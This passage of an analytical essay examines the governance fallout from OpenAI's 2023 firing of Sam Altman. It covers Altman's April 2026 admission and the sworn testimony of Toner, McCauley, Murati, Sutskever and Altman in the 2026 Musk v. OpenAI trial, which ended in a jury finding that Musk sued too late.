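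Some facts support Altman's view. The prior board was small and had deadlocked over new members, and four people could remove the chief executive in an afternoon without taking much advice. The directors who joined in March 2024 had run or advised large institutions, and OpenAI noted that one of them, Desmond-Hellmann, had sat on Pfizer's board. Altman told Fridman that Taylor wanted to recruit directors in groups so that together they would cover nonprofit work, business, law and governance. The stricter conflict-of-interest policy and the whistleblower hotline also relate to earlier problems. In 2023, executives with complaints about Altman had taken them to individual directors through private conversations and screenshots.

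These changes make a hasty dismissal less likely and give employees a safer way to complain. They do much less about the failure Altman described to Fridman, because employees and investors could revolt again and every director now knows how the last attempt ended. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) noted that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI but saw "little chance of another dramatic termination". If that means the board couldn't act even with good reason, then Mowshowitz is right that governance is weaker on the point that mattered most in 2023, even though some would call the result stability.

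Altman still defends the idea behind the original structure. In September 2026 he told Fortune that OpenAI needed its "incredibly complicated structure" so that it could make decisions against its shareholders' interests. He said that if AI development had to slow down, he would be willing to tell investors so, and that this was "not a hard decision" (Sataua, 2026, *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*). That is close to the principle he had admired in Toner, but his example assumes a chief executive who is willing to act, and the prior board was there partly in case the chief executive wasn't.

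### The admission of April 2026

Early on 10 April 2026, a few days after the New Yorker published its investigation, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reported that nobody was hurt and that police arrested a man that day. That afternoon Altman put up a blog post with a photograph of his family. He called the New Yorker article "incendiary" and said he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He then wrote about his own mistakes, in passages that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quoted at length.

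Altman wrote that he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", which had "led to a huge mess for the company". He apologised to people he had hurt and called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation". TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* described the post as a mixture of grievance and confession.

The confession goes further than *Reflections* because Altman now says that his own behaviour helped to cause the crisis. In January 2025 he described the firing as a failure by a group of people that included him, but did not link anything he had done to the outcome. His admission makes it harder to treat the affair as simply a good chief executive meeting an inexperienced board. But he still describes a "conflict", as if between equals, when the directors' complaint was that he had kept them from overseeing him. He doesn't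 say what he did badly. He also had a strong reason to be careful, because Musk's lawsuit was about to go to trial and Musk was asking the court to remove Altman as chief executive.

In the sentence just before, Altman wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", which had "caused great pain for me and OpenAI". He had earlier called himself "extremely not a fighter, anti-confrontation" on The Social Radars, a podcast hosted by two of his old colleagues from Y Combinator. There he gave this only as his reason for not thinking of himself as formidable, but by April 2026 he considered it a fault.

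He did not say that this fault explained his trouble with the board, though putting the two admissions side by side suggests it. A person who hates confrontation may well work around a colleague instead of arguing with her, or leave a director's false belief uncorrected to avoid a row. That could be true even of Altman, who had tried to get several directors removed and then demanded that all of them quit. If he did work around people or leave them misinformed, he could sincerely think of it as avoiding conflict, and the directors could just as sincerely call it a lack of candour.

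## The dispute under oath: Musk v. OpenAI, 2026

A month after that blog post, Altman had to answer questions under oath about the firing. Elon Musk had sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He also owns a competitor, xAI, which he launched in 2023 and which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

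The firing came up because the case depended heavily on credibility. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Altman's former colleagues to attack his honesty. The lawyers had every reason to draw out the most damaging testimony, but the former directors and executives were now saying under oath what the public had mostly heard from a podcast or from anonymous sources.

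### What Keach Hagey had reported

Few of the incidents were new by then. In 2025 Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal had published a detailed account of the firing, drawn from her book about Altman. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* went through its main allegations, several of which concern the internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Hagey, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Altman didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and that he told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, though the company's top lawyer denied saying so.

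Hagey also reported that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, when McCauley had said no such thing. She reported that Altman described his ownership of the Startup Fund as temporary and for tax reasons. OpenAI had given Axios a different reason, that using his name was the quickest way to start.

Her account suggests that the directors stayed silent in November 2023 because much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they were trying to protect. They even made Murati interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman.

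The directors could have been sincere and still have misread some of what Altman said to them, which is roughly the position Altman took in court. This possibility falls outside the two that Mowshowitz thought the reporting left, which were that the directors had a duty to fire Altman or that they were "outright lying about what happened".

### Toner and McCauley

The jury saw both former directors on video. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing, but a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also mentioned "his manipulation of board processes" and concerns two of his senior managers had raised, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Her testimony was close to what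 she had said on the podcast two years earlier.

She said more specifically that it began when Sutskever reached out to her side of the board to confide his worries. Sutskever's lawyer had earlier called the claim that he approached the board "categorically false". Sutskever testified that he wrote his memo at the other directors' request. He may have spoken to them first and written the memo when they asked for one, but in that case his lawyer's denial was true only in a very narrow sense, if at all.

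McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and the complaints of senior leaders, and that his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events". The Mendocino Voice (2026) described her as nervous and at times halting. She testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026), in which other people were "copying" the dishonesty. On this point she was repeating what managers had told her, so her sworn testimony adds little to the article she wrote with Toner in 2024.

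McCauley was a much better witness on the attempt to remove Toner. She testified that Altman had misrepresented her position on Toner to another director, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. McCauley knows best what she thought about Toner's seat, but she was not part of the conversation in which Altman is supposed to have misreported it. By Hagey's account, the other person was Sutskever, and whether this was a lie or a misunderstanding depends on exactly what Altman said to him.

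### Murati's safety review and Sutskever's memo

In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No." Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon and Altman were saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review anyway.

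Unlike Toner's 2024 accusation about safety processes, this story has a date range, a named lawyer and a subject that can be checked. It is still Murati's account of two conversations. Kwon, who has stayed at OpenAI as chief strategy officer, is the obvious person to confirm or correct it. Altman may have misunderstood something Kwon told him, but a chief executive who tells a colleague that a safety check can legally be skipped ought to be sure of it.

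Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati when he asked Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely saying that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati was talking about the same model, as Hagey's account suggests, her testimony contradicts part of Molo's premise, because she swore that the review took place.

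Murati's wider complaint was that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She answered "Not always" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. But she described her criticism as "completely management related", which is milder than the charge the directors drew from it.

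In his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reported that the directors relied partly on the memo when they voted 4–0 to fire Altman. Sutskever confirmed on the stand on 11 May that he had written it. He had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

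Both witnesses nonetheless helped Altman return. Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called it "a Hail Mary". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that he also faulted his fellow directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". Sutskever had voted for the firing, but his account largely matches WilmerHale's criticism of the prior board's haste.

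Murati went further in Altman's favour, saying she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She repeated that view at a Bloomberg conference in June, adding that she had always known she needed to provide continuity and restore order that weekend. Toner said in her deposition that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who decided it, 凤凰网科技 reported.

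Their support for his return is evidence that they thought OpenAI needed Altman, or at least could not survive losing him in that way. It is much weaker evidence about whether he had been truthful. Sutskever switched because of the danger to the company, not because he had discovered that his memo was wrong. Both have since founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, which might make them readier to criticise Altman, but Sutskever also disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he had a great deal to lose by damaging the company.

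### Altman and Taylor answer

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said he believed so, and later called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked again whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. He conceded that he had occasionally told lies.

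Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree with it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The courtroom column *I've seen Sam Altman in action plenty of* (2026) describes him repeatedly saying that he hadn't heard McCauley's testimony. When Molo asked whether it was important to him to find out what was going on in the trial, Altman said yes, but that he also had "a very busy day job".

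Altman's position was odd for a defendant whose honesty was a central theme of the trial, since McCauley's testimony had been public for five days. He could deny a general charge of dishonesty without having followed her testimony, but he couldn't rebut a claim about an incident he said he knew nothing about.

Altman's fuller answer was that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). He said he felt bad about the misunderstandings and also spoke of "a big difference" of opinion with the directors. This answer concerns his intentions, and it could be true even if he often left the board with the wrong idea. It fits the ChatGPT launch better than it fits Murati's story, where the question is whether a lawyer had said something.

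Altman went further than before in questioning the directors' stated reason for firing him. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) quotes him as saying of their complaint about candour, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and adding that "they asked me to come back the next morning". He offered no other motive, unless he meant the difference of opinion. But WilmerHale had found that the prior board's announcement accurately recounted its rationales, and OpenAI had relied on that review for two years.

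The invitation to return is reasonable to bring up, since it looks strange for directors to fire someone they can't trust and call him the next day. But within another day, the board had chosen Shear instead. Some directors were clearly having second thoughts about the consequences. Sutskever's testimony shows how a director could want Altman back for the company's sake while still not believing him.

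Molo also played the podcast clip in which Altman said that the board's power to fire him hadn't quite worked in practice. On redirect, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, had Altman clarify that the outgoing directors had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed the new board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That is procedurally correct, but Altman had testified that he would come back only if the old board left and he got one that "would work with me", so the directors were approving terms he had set.

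Daily Journal reported that the rest of the redirect was about how Musk had abandoned his co-founders, wanted control and grown jealous. Savitt told reporters afterwards that Molo had barked at Altman "like a dog" and given him no real opportunity to defend himself. That is a fair complaint about cross-examination, but redirect exists to repair the damage, and Savitt seems to have used it mainly to turn the jury's attention back to Musk. This was probably sound tactics in a case about Musk's donations.

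Taylor had started testifying the day before. He said Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had grown OpenAI beyond his expectations, WIRED reported. In 2024, after six months of working with Altman, Taylor and Summers had called him "highly forthcoming". Taylor's judgement had hardly changed, but it carries more weight because by May 2026 he had worked with Altman for about two and a half years. This time he also gave an example, saying that Altman had recused himself from approving a 2024 deal with Reddit, in which Altman holds shares, but had stepped in to "bring down the temperature" when the talks seemed to be heading for a lawsuit. As in 2024, Taylor could vouch only for Altman's conduct towards the new board.

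### How much the testimony added

Four people testified under oath that Altman had been dishonest, but their accounts were not independent. Toner and McCauley learned much of what they knew from Sutskever and Murati, and Sutskever's examples, by Hagey's account, came largely with screenshots from Murati's messages. A good deal of the case against Altman therefore traces back to Murati, so a mistake of hers could have spread to the others' evidence. But she thought the directors were wrong to fire him, which makes her more believable about his faults than someone who had to defend the firing.

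Murati's story about the safety review also doesn't quite prove Toner's 2024 allegation that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Murati described him giving inaccurate information about one such process to an executive. Hagey's report about the three GPT-4 enhancements is closer to Toner's accusation, but it depends on what Toner found when she checked.

Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, was the second witness to support the complaint about its release. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that it happened "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis left the board before the firing, so if she is right, the directors did not first raise this complaint afterwards to justify themselves. But she is far from neutral. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that she works for Musk's company Neuralink,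 has four children with him and was at first his co-plaintiff.

Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Molo contrasted this with Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in the company. The statement may have been literally accurate, since he did not hold the stake directly, but it was incomplete. It gives some support to Toner's claim that he presented himself as having no financial interest, though not to any suggestion that he profited from the Startup Fund.

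### The verdict

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, and the law gave him three years to sue. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but that Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

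Musk called the outcome a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out is a question of fact. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

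Outside the court, Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that the jury had sidestepped the central questions of the case. The finding that Musk sued too late does not settle whether his complaint was justified or why he made it.

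The verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with the previous board. Even if Musk had sued in time, the jurors would have had to decide whether Altman and Brockman broke a charitable trust, not whether Altman misled Toner or McCauley. They might have considered the former directors' testimony in deciding how far to believe Altman about OpenAI's early years, but a verdict for either side would not have shown which of the alleged incidents they thought had happened.
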